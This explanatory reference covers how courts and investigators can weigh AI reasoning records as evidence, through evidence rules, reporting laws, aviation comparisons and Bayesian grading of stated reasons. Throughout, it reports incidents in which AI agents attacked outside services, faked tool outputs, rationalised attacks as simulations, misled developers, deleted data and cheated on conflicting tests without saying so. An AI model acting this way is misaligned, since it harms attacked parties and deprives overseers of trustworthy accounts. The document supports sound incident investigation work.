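After an incident, a judge or regulator may have to decide what a model's reasoning proves without being able to rerun the model. Under US federal evidence rules, a party could probably use a raw chain of thought to show what the model wrote. Using it to show why the model acted is harder, and using a reasoning summary for either purpose is harder still. The legal commentary so far cites no decision that admits or excludes a model's reasoning, so lawyers are applying general rules to a new kind of record.

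### Getting hold of the reasoning

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including electronic ones. Failure First, a research project, analysed the question in March 2026 and saw no serious argument that reasoning traces are exempt, though it warns that its analysis isn't legal opinion. A company has to preserve the traces once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court may penalise it if it continues routine deletion after that. The company can still object that handing over millions of tokens would cost more than the case justifies.

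The company that deployed the agent often can't produce the raw reasoning text because it never had it. The person suing can subpoena the provider instead, but the provider may object that the text is a trade secret. Failure First considers it an open question whether that objection would succeed. A court could compromise by letting only the lawyers and their experts read the text. If the deployer saved encrypted copies of the reasoning, it can hand those over, but an order against the deployer alone would achieve little because only the provider can decrypt them.

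Lawyer-client privilege is unlikely to protect reasoning from an agent's ordinary work, but it might protect reasoning from tests that a company's lawyers commissioned so they could give legal advice. Failure First points out that this creates a bad incentive, since a company that tests its agents openly produces evidence against itself, which it might avoid by testing them through its lawyers. Similarly, if lawyers commission the reruns after an incident, the court may never see the most informative experiments on why the model acted as it did.

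### Authenticity

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party only to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. To authenticate a raw chain of thought, an engineer could explain how the provider's software copies the model's text into a log. Rule 901(b)(9) accepts this testimony if it shows that the process "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead of live testimony.

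An accurate result here means a faithful copy of the model's text, whether or not that text gives the model's real reasons. The committee that drafts these rules, chaired by Furman, a federal judge, makes a similar distinction in its proposed guidance, which notes that a certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to abolish Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines that proposal by studying how courts have used the rule.

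A deployer can easily authenticate a reasoning summary as the text its provider sent. To present it as a record of the model's reasoning, the deployer would also need evidence that the summariser is accurate, and outsiders can rarely measure its accuracy.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first present evidence that would support that finding. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text and partial fabrications, so it could apply to a real log in which an agent had faked a tool output, as agents did in the Hugging Face attack. An opponent would need evidence about the particular transcript, not just about others from the same incident. The provider could answer with a second log that the agent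 could not change.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed adding to the draft's guidance. They include a party offering a derivative without the original file, and that party being known to use generative AI. Both would be present in almost any dispute over a reasoning summary, so they would be weak evidence of forgery. Gaps in custody and inconsistent timestamps, which are also on the list, would be more useful.

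Brinsa expects courts to rely increasingly on a file's history, and points out that someone usually owns that history. The provider normally owns the history of a chain of thought, and may also be the defendant.

### Hearsay

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what somebody else said outside court to prove that it was true, because the other side can't cross-examine a person who isn't there. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts, so a model's text seems to fall outside the rule. Furman reports the committee's view that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

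Oddly, this may make a model's words easier to use in court than a person's. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. In the Replit case, Lemkin could presumably have told a court that the coding agent wrote that it had panicked.

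Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could then use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. One exception that would suit reasoning records well is Rule 803(3), which admits a person's statement of their motive, intention or plan at the time, but generally not a statement of memory offered to prove what the person remembers. Courts applying this rule to a model would tend to admit "I will delete this folder because it is unused", written just before the deletion, and exclude "I deleted it because I panicked", written the next day.

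But the exception assumes that people usually know their own current motives, and the hint experiments give good reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reports its motives reliably. A court that applied the exception to a model would be right to prefer the chain of thought to the later explanation, but it could easily give the chain of thought too much weight.

Failure First suggests that reasoning traces could also qualify as business records, which are another exception to the hearsay rule. But that exception requires information from a person with knowledge, and it is unnecessary if machine text isn't hearsay. The hearsay rule still applies to people's words in the transcript. If an agent's reasoning quotes an employee's email saying that the backups were safe, a party using the email to prove they were safe would face a hearsay objection.

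### Originals and summaries

Under Rule 1002, a party that wants to prove what a piece of writing contains must generally produce the original. For electronic records, any accurate printout counts as an original, so a complete export of a chain of thought should qualify. A reasoning summary does not qualify as an original of the chain of thought, because its wording differs.

The record a party needs to produce depends on what it wants to prove. Suppose a user approved a deletion after seeing only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the dispute is over what the user knew, the summary is the original, and the party doesn't need the raw chain of thought. If the dispute is over what the model had written about the backups, a party with only the summary needs an exception to the rule requiring the original.

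Rule 1004 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists several exceptions to the requirement that a party produce the original. A party can use other evidence of the contents if the original is gone and the party didn't destroy it in bad faith, if no court process can obtain it, or if the opponent had it, knew it would be needed and failed to produce it. A customer suing a provider that withholds the raw reasoning text could rely on this last exception to introduce a summary instead. It would be strange if the provider could then object that the summary was incomplete.

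Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, provided that it makes the originals available to the other side. A provider that used this rule for its own reasoning summary would have to disclose the full reasoning text, which it normally keeps secret. The rule better suits the digests that analysis agents write for investigators, because they are meant to condense large amounts of evidence. The other side could check a digest against the transcripts and challenge its errors. Courts have not settled how to treat a model's summary under these rules.

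### The standard for expert evidence

Rule 702 requires a party to show that expert evidence will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. The rule already covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party introduces without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works.

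The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. According to Furman, some commenters thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought one already existed, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

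Rule 707 is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposed rule, but revised the draft and arranged for technology experts to examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

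The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a careful judge might ask. It would apply to AI output that would count as expert evidence if it came from a human witness, and it would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that output. Claude Mythos 5 wrote, in effect, that the certificates on its network were signs of a simulation. A human engineer who testified to that would be giving an expert opinion. But a party would more likely offer the remark to show why the model attacked, and a person who states their own reasons isn't giving expert evidence. So it is unclear whether the draft would cover a raw chain of thought offered as the model's reasons.

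An expert will probably have to explain to the court what a chain of thought can and can't show, and Rule 702 already applies to that expert. Failure First predicts that the court will consider research on faithfulness when it assesses the expert's method. It cites a study of 75,000 trials in which the reasoning was often a rationalisation, and in which models invented other explanations for answers that were determined by text the researchers had inserted into their reasoning.

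The draft's guidance recommends several checks that apply directly to reasoning records. A court should consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, which nobody has done for explanations of day-long agent runs. It should also consider what the system deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. In the Hugging Face case, nobody outside OpenAI could have reproduced anything without the main model.

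A reasoning summary would do worse. It is one model's account of another's text, much like a specialist's account of a long technical document, so the case for applying the expert standard is stronger. The draft's guidance would let a party that can't explain how a system works show instead that the system has a low error rate. A party couldn't do that for a summary from an unnamed model with no published error rate. Resampling experiments are in a better position because they include controls and margins of error.

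### Accountability and a model's state of mind

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. They call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy". In law, a conspiracy involves agreement and intent, and almost all the evidence of both in that attack comes from the agents' messages and reasoning.

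*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a technical reason to expect some candour in reasoning records. When developers train a reasoning model by rewarding its final answer, they don't directly supervise the reasoning, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Courts and regulators would lose that evidence if developers replaced readable reasoning with something else. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) also criticises the "sanitized summary" that users see, and treats the decision to hide the full text as a decision about whether outside auditors can interpret the system.

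One serious objection is that the evidence itself may be unreliable. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Mythos 5's reasoning misled its developer for six weeks, whether or not the model intended it to.

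The other objection concerns inferring a state of mind from text. Criminal liability generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, as Just Security explains. Courts almost always infer a person's mental state from outward evidence such as speech and writing. Future of Citizenship's *Mens ReAI* considers whether they could do the same for an AI system, and advises against moving too quickly. Failure First goes further and argues that a reasoning trace isn't evidence of intent, because AI systems have no intent that the law recognises. A trace in which an agent notes a risk and goes ahead shows that the system generated that text. By Failure First's account, no court had decided whether this amounts to awareness.

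Judges can infer intent from a person's diary partly because they have long experience of how people's words relate to their motives. They have very little of that experience with models, which is a good reason for caution about inferring intent from a reasoning record. This weakens the accountability argument less than it seems to, because the defendant is usually a company or a person. In a negligence case, it may be enough that the deployer's own system had produced a warning about the backups and nobody had arranged to read it, without the court deciding whether the agent knew that the folder held the only backups. Failure First makes much the same point about information available within a deployer's system.

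Failure First expects plaintiffs to treat a trace like a decision-maker's notes and defendants to dismiss it as a statistical artefact, but the sides could easily be reversed. In July 2026, Anthropic relied on what Mythos 5 had written, which made the incident look like an operational failure. A court should be especially wary when a company uses its model's stated good faith to reduce its own blame, since the company also trained the model.

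Hiding the reasoning carries legal risks too. A provider that hides its model's reasoning from customers may learn from it that the model often notices hazards and proceeds anyway. Failure First argues that the provider might then be liable for failing to warn those customers. It treats fraud as much harder to establish, because a provider may have hidden the text to protect trade secrets or simplify its product.

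### What the reporting laws require

Laws on AI incidents mostly require prompt notice. They specify much less about how a developer should establish the cause, and none of the three main laws expressly requires the developer to keep or disclose a model's raw reasoning.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Cause | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, less for deaths and some other cases | Provider must investigate | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Adopted in 2024, with duties starting in stages |
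| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short description of the incident | No rule on keeping evidence of the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A short description of the incident | No rule on keeping raw reasoning | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU Act comes closest to protecting evidence. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act also requires these systems to log events automatically. According to Failure First, it is an open question whether reasoning counts as part of these logs. The logging duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many systems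 until as late as December 2027. Investigators will need to check which date applies to the system they are examining.

The EU duty to report depends on whether an AI system caused harm, while this kind of investigation is usually about why the system acted as it did. A provider must report once it finds that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If an agent deleted a hospital's records, that link is obvious from the tool calls, so the provider can be certain that it must report without knowing why the agent deleted them.

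The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice promise more than the Act requires. They agree to provide a root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, and to keep the information they gather for at least five years. A developer that bases its analysis on a chain of thought would find it hard to argue that the chain of thought isn't part of that information.

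California's law requires a developer to report an incident in which a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt. The developer will often need to read the model's reasoning to decide whether it was deceptive or merely confused. The law does not require the developer to keep that reasoning, even though the duty to report depends on this judgement.

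LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes the state laws, including a third one in Illinois, for requiring reports of certain incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor who arrives months after an incident may find that the provider has already deleted the logs.

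Matias and Zhang make a similar criticism of the RAISE Act. They argue that without standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, transparency efforts will be unreliable. They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because the developer of a freely downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's computers. The deployer may then be the only one with the raw reasoning, but these laws mainly target the developer.

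Courts can put some pressure on manufacturers to disclose reasoning records where the reporting laws don't. A new EU product liability law covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Failure First expects this presumption to give claimants a powerful way to obtain reasoning traces.

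The same analysis compares hidden reasoning with drug safety. Pharmaceutical companies must report adverse reactions they learn about from any source, including their own data. A comparable rule would require a provider to report that its model repeatedly identified hazards in its reasoning and went ahead, even before anyone was hurt. According to Failure First, no such rule existed as of March 2026.

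### Cockpit voice recordings

Air accident investigators have long used records of what people said before an accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually forms a group to transcribe the cockpit voice recording. An NTSB specialist leads the group, which can include people from the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. They listen to the recording together and agree on a transcript, which marks words they couldn't make out, words they weren't sure of, and places where they left out swearing or irrelevant remarks.

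US law prohibits the NTSB from publishing the audio recording and lets it release only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The law also restricts what people who sue over the accident can use, but a judge can listen to the recording in private and allow them to use more of it if they couldn't otherwise get a fair trial.

Because the cockpit voice recorder's transcript isn't sufficient by itself, investigators align it with the flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. Both recorders register when a pilot transmits by radio, and air traffic control's recordings help fix the time. If the captain calls for the flaps but the data show they never moved, investigators know something went wrong between the order and the action.

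AI investigations would improve if people with opposing interests agreed on what the important passages of a chain of thought mean and marked the doubtful ones, as Wijk and colleagues did with angle brackets. An independent body could also decide which passages are relevant enough to publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the number of verbatim passages, even though its own product was under investigation.

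Flight recordings can also be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the relevant part.

A chain of thought differs from a cockpit voice recording in at least two ways. A voice recorder captures what pilots say to each other and to the ground, and nobody takes that for a complete record of what they were thinking. People are much more likely to mistake a chain of thought for a complete record of the model's thinking. A chain of thought can also reveal the kind of plan a pilot would never say aloud.

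Flight data are a better check than most AI logs. Failure First notes that a flight data recorder captures instrument readings. Tool outputs are the nearest equivalent in an AI log, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack learned to fake them. Pilots have no comparable way to edit the altitude record in flight. Investigators also take physical custody of the recorders after an accident, while an AI company usually keeps the logs and decides who can read them.

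Cockpit recordings and model reasoning are also kept secret for different reasons. Restrictions on cockpit recordings protect the crew's privacy and encourage pilots to speak freely. AI providers mostly withhold reasoning to prevent misuse and protect intellectual property. The nearest equivalent to protecting frank speech is not training a model on its chain of thought, and a developer who does this can still disclose the chain of thought to a court.

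A developer that has preserved the model and the transcript can rerun an incident hundreds of times, changing one detail. This gives AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a flight with the same crew and one warning light changed. A preservation rule copied from aviation would cover only the recordings, so a rule for AI incidents would need to cover the model as well.

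## Setting the weight and wording the finding

After collecting the records and running what tests they can, investigators still have to decide how much weight to give each statement and write a finding that claims no more than they know. An admission in the model's text can come close to settling a question, while a silence or an excuse usually changes the odds very little.

### Admissions, silences and excuses

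An admission is a statement that a model would rarely write if it weren't true, such as "the user is in a hurry, so I'll skip the check". A search for a justification wouldn't produce it, because it doesn't justify the action. Järviniemi and colleagues ran several models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. When Claude Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack on an outsider, its reasoning was unflattering enough to be believable, because it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a captcha, and not the harm the attack might do.

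Silence here means the reasoning doesn't mention a factor the investigator suspects. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident, models reasoned about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When asked directly, the same models consistently answered that attacking would harm real people, so their silence was poor evidence that they lacked the information. Silence about one influence also doesn't make the stated reasons false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that affected the answer.

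An excuse is a statement that would make the action acceptable if it were true. An honestly mistaken model and one indifferent to the truth would both write it, but investigators can check the grounds for it. Mythos 5 often inferred that a software maintainer was an AI persona because the maintainer's repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way.

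Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This one-sidedness is a better sign of motivated reasoning than any single bad argument. But researchers who know that the maintainer is real may be quicker to reject arguments that the maintainer is simulated.

The same model can make both admissions and excuses. Claude Opus 4.7 admitted that its target was a real company, but it also wrote, as an excuse, that the company was part of the exercise.

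### A worked example

Suppose an agent deleted a server folder after its user asked for the job to be done in ten minutes, and the investigator starts with even odds that the deadline contributed to the deletion. Every rate in this example is illustrative. Hint experiments have found mention rates around 25%, but nobody has measured these rates for agents in real incidents.

Assume that the raw chain of thought mentions the deadline as a reason 25% of the time when it is a real cause and 1% of the time when it isn't:

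likelihood ratio of a mention = 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25

likelihood ratio of silence = 0.75 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.76

A mention raises the probability from 50% to 96%, while silence lowers it only to 43%.

Now suppose the investigator has only a summary. Assume that the summariser keeps 60% of mentions and invents one in 1% of cases:

likelihood ratio of a mention = (0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.01) = 0.15 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 9.4

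likelihood ratio of silence = 0.85 ÷ 0.984 ≈ 0.86

A mention in the summary gives a probability of 90%, and silence gives 46%. (The calculation ignores invented mentions that happen to name the real cause. Including them would raise the ratio for a mention to about 10.)

An excuse bears on a different hypothesis, that the model was sincere. Assume that 95% of sincere models and 70% of indifferent ones would write "this is a simulation" before attacking a real system:

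likelihood ratio of the excuse = 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

An excuse raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 58%. On the same assumptions, a missing excuse would be more informative. It would lower the probability from 50% to 14%, because 5% of sincere models would fail to write one, compared with 30% of indifferent models.

### How far the rates matter

The weight to give a cause's appearance in the reasoning record depends heavily on how often the model's records include false causes, while the weight to give its absence depends mostly on how often they include real ones.

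| Mentions a real cause | Mentions a false cause | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |
| 25% | 5% | 83% | 44% |
| 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |

Researchers have studied omitted causes much more than false mentions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that a model may mention a cue while checking its answer even though the cue had no influence. An agent may also mention a deadline only because it is restating the request. Investigators should therefore count a mention only when the reasoning connects the factor to the action. If they have access to the model, they can estimate the false-mention rate by planting factors that turn out to have no effect and counting how often the model cites them.

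The rates also differ greatly between models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs and clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never explained it. These figures seem to describe what the models told their team, so they aren't rates for raw reasoning. If they were, the lack of an explanation in Kimi's reasoning would lower the probability from 50% to about 14%, but the same lack in Gemini's would barely change it.

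An excuse is better evidence of sincerity if indifferent models seldom write it. If only 20% of them did, the probability of sincerity would rise from 50% to 83%, but it would stay at 50% if they wrote it as often as sincere models did.

The starting odds matter just as much. If the investigator first gave the deadline a 10% chance of having contributed, a mention in the raw reasoning would raise that to 74%, but a mention in the summary only to 51%. Investigators who can't measure the rates or agree on a starting point should publish the result for a range of values. If the conclusion changes within that range, the evidence hasn't settled the question.

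### Why repetition adds so little

In 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. If each statement were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, the odds that the model was sincere would be about 10³¹ to 1, which is absurd.

The mistake is to treat each statement as if the model had not written the earlier ones. Once "simulation" is in its context, the model is likely to write it again. The correct ratio for a repetition is

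P(repetition | earlier statement, sincere) ÷ P(repetition | earlier statement, indifferent)

If sincere and indifferent models would repeat the statement equally often, this ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 58% no matter how many times the model writes it.

Asking a model the same question many times has a similar problem. Anthropic notes that extra answers sampled from the same action would have added little precision, because they were highly correlated. A standard formula for clustered samples shows how little:

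effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of answers and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, then 40 answers from one point in a run give about as much information as two from unrelated points.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends collecting lines of evidence that don't share the same weaknesses. Ten quotations from the reasoning record and a summary of them all depend on what the model wrote. A server log doesn't, and neither does a count of how often the model acts when investigators change the evidence.

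One such test can outweigh any number of excuses. Suppose investigators make it clear in a rerun that the target is real, and that 5% of sincere models and 60% of indifferent ones would still attack. If the model attacks, the probability that it was sincere falls from 58% to about 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a test like this on Mythos 5 by editing the summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model kept attacking in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

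### Existing scales and standards

Several published schemes grade evidence about AI agents, though they measure different things. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, grades evidence by its source. Level A is attributable evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable secondary reporting, and Level C is unverified inference or wording found only in an AI-generated answer. Level C can prompt questions but can't establish facts. This scheme guards against rumour but doesn't assess how a claim was tested. Anthropic's July explanation, for example, would count as Level A because it came from a party to the incident.

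*AgentStripes* (2026) rates the safeguards and other capabilities of AI agents, and separately grades the evidence for each rating. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described gets a high rating but a low evidence grade. Code counts as stronger evidence than a description, and there are further levels for evidence from running the system. The levels rank checks by strength and are not probabilities. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) scores public reports of deceptive AI behaviour, and gives zero to any report without a transcript.

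Accident investigators have a clearer standard for causes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau tests whether a factor existed and then whether it had an influence (*Investigation report terminology*). A factor counts as contributing if, without it, the accident or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) gives the threshold as a probability of more than 66% for factors close to the accident, compared with more than 50% in civil cases.

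The 66% threshold is useful for the folder. In the worked example, if the investigator starts at even odds, a mention in the raw reasoning is enough to pass the threshold, but the excuse isn't. If the investigator starts at 10%, the raw mention is still enough, but the summary isn't.

ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the bureau judges causes link by link. This suits AI incidents, where a deadline may lead an agent to skip a check and the skipped check may lead to a deletion. But if each link is 70% likely and the two are independent, the whole chain is only 49% likely. A report should state whether its confidence applies to a link or to the chain.

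### A graded scale for stated reasons

The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It grades the evidence for a particular stated reason.

| Grade | Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After-the-fact explanation with nothing to support it | "When asked, the model gave this reason." |
| 2 | Reasoning summary without the original | "The summary attributes this reason to the model." |
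| 3 | Intact raw chain of thought | "The model wrote this before it acted." For an admission, also "This probably contributed", with the assumed rates. |
| 4 | Raw chain of thought that matches independent logs | "The model wrote this, and the logs confirm the events it described." The wording on cause is the same as for grade 3. |
| 5 | Grade 4 evidence plus controlled reruns of the same model | "This made the action more likely", with the size of the effect, or "The tests did not support this reason." |

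A reasoning summary gets only grade 2, even though a mention in one reached 90% in the worked example. That figure depends on how often the summariser invents mentions, which outsiders usually can't measure.

Each grade applies to one claim, not to a whole incident. The evidence that agents broke into Hugging Face is strong, because the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face's separate logs both record the attack. Wijk and colleagues' evidence about motive was mostly grade 3, and analysis agents had selected and labelled much of it. In its July explanation, Anthropic treated an excuse in grade 3 evidence as if it established both what the model believed and why it acted. Its September reruns provided grade 5 evidence, largely against the model's stated reason. A high grade therefore means that investigators tested the reason thoroughly, whether or not the tests supported it.

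Investigators should lower the grade if the developer trained the model on its reasoning or if the agent may have altered the relevant part of the log. They can establish a cause even if the provider withholds the entire reasoning record. For example, if removing a deadline sharply reduces deletions, the deadline helped cause them.

No grade is enough by itself to justify writing "the model believed". To use that wording, the model's answers and actions should both fit the belief, and they should change when the evidence changes but not when the audience does. If the answers and actions conflict, "the model acted as if" is usually more accurate.

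### Wording the finding

"The model wrote" is a claim about text, "the model believed" is a claim about what the model took to be true, and "this caused the action" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary words make these claims easy to confuse. "Realised" implies that the model held a belief and that the belief was correct, "admitted" implies that a statement was true, and "because" is a claim about cause.

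Even careful investigators sometimes word a finding more strongly than their evidence supports. Wijk and colleagues write that agents "joined because they believed" that helping the message board's research would be broadly useful, but their evidence was what the agents wrote, and they couldn't rerun the main model. "Agents that joined often wrote that helping the board would be useful" would have been safer. Elsewhere, they refer more exactly to the agents' "verbalized reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues are also careful, writing that Mythos 5 "likely engages in" motivated reasoning and that their evidence about that reasoning's origins in training is relatively indirect.

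Findings based on reruns also need precise wording. In the invented resampling results, the agent deleted the folder in 75% of runs with the deadline and 30% without it. The deadline clearly made deletion more likely, but it is less certain that the deletion in the actual incident depended on it. If the deadline never prevents a deletion, 45 of every 75 deletions in runs with the deadline, or 60%, wouldn't have happened without it. That would meet a civil standard of 50% but not the ATSB's 66%.

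Early findings should be narrower. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a more limited one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that an early assessment set out the observations, competing explanations, confidence levels, unresolved disagreements and limits of the evidence. A preliminary finding on the folder might read:

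> The server's log confirms that the agent deleted the folder at 14:02. The provider's summary of the agent's reasoning describes the folder as unused. The investigators have not seen the raw reasoning and do not know what the model believed. They are considering three explanations but have not yet tested any of them: the agent misread the folder's contents, it skipped a check because of the deadline, or faulty software showed it the wrong folder. The provider has agreed to preserve the transcript and the model.

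A final finding, again with invented results, might read:

> In the complete raw chain of thought, immediately before the delete command, the model wrote that the folder was unused. The investigators make no finding about whether the model believed this. When they paused the run at that point and asked what the folder contained, the model answered "backups" in 22 of 40 replies. The deadline made the deletion more likely. The agent deleted the folder in 30 of 40 reruns with the deadline and 12 of 40 without. Rewording the deadline made almost no difference. When the investigators removed the line calling the folder unused, the agent still deleted it in 28 of 40 reruns. They therefore found no clear evidence that the stated reason caused the deletion.

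The wording "no clear evidence" is deliberate, because a small drop, from 30 to 28, doesn't prove that the line had no effect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises changing one's mind very little when a predicted effect fails to appear, unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have detected it.

### What the report should disclose

Readers can check the wording only if they know what lies behind it. A report should disclose:

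- **The type of record behind each quotation.** Järviniemi and colleagues label excerpts as unsummarised reasoning or as answers to questions. They also explain how they chose their examples, which they picked for clarity from a small random set that a classifier had flagged.
- **Redactions.** The report should name who made them and why, and say whether they affected the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues put a statement about this at the top of their report.
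- **Who summarised what.** This includes the provider's summariser and the investigators' own analysis agents, with the model behind each one and how much of its work a person checked.
- **Gaps and possible tampering**, including anything lost when software shortened the transcript.
- **The model version, its settings and any training on its reasoning.** *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained on reasoning. They affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
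- **Tests not run.** The report should give the reason for each one and name anyone who refused access. It should also include tests that failed or gave unclear results.
- **Assumed rates and starting odds**, if the report gives a probability.

### Whether caution protects developers

A developer's responsibility often doesn't depend on the model's motive. Investigators can find that a company left an internet connection open without deciding what the model believed. A developer may still welcome a report that leaves motive open, because "cause not established" can sound like an acquittal. But caution about a model's stated reasons also weakens a developer's defence when it relies on them, as Anthropic's did in July.

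Safety investigators keep blame separate from explanation. ATSB's *Purpose of safety investigations* states that the bureau does not apportion blame or provide a means of determining liability, but that its reports must contain enough factual material to support their findings. AI investigators can likewise leave liability to the courts, which have their own rules on evidence. Investigators should still report factors that fall just short of their threshold. A factor with a 60% chance of having contributed would fail the ATSB's test, but if the report omitted it, readers could think investigators had ruled it out.

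The objection is strongest when the developer controls the tests. A company could refuse to rerun its model and then point out that nobody had established the cause. The report should then state plainly that the cause remains unknown because the company refused.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that letting the stakes influence how one assesses evidence can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias. This is a reply to some people who would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Investigators can keep the stakes out of their assessment by separating the finding from the response. A company might reasonably suspend a model over a 20% chance that it knowingly attacked a real system, but the report should still give the figure as 20%.

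### Whether caution discards the best evidence

Researchers who work with reasoning records value them highly. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, and Järviniemi and colleagues write that analysing the chain of thought was crucial to understanding AISI's incident. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that intent often appears in a model's reasoning before it appears in the model's actions.

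Investigators can still use all of this evidence after grading it. In the worked example, one line of raw reasoning raised the probability of a cause from 50% to 96%, a larger change than many experiments could produce. Silences and excuses lose most of their weight. Reasoning that is weak evidence of a cause can still suggest which experiment to run.

The amount of evidence required should depend on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for a log analysis depends on its goal, and that a few confirmed cases may be enough to show that an agent does something dangerous. If an agent writes out a plan to steal credentials and the logs show it carrying out that plan, investigators can report both facts without many reruns. They do need reruns to say why the agent made the plan or whether a proposed fix would stop it next time.

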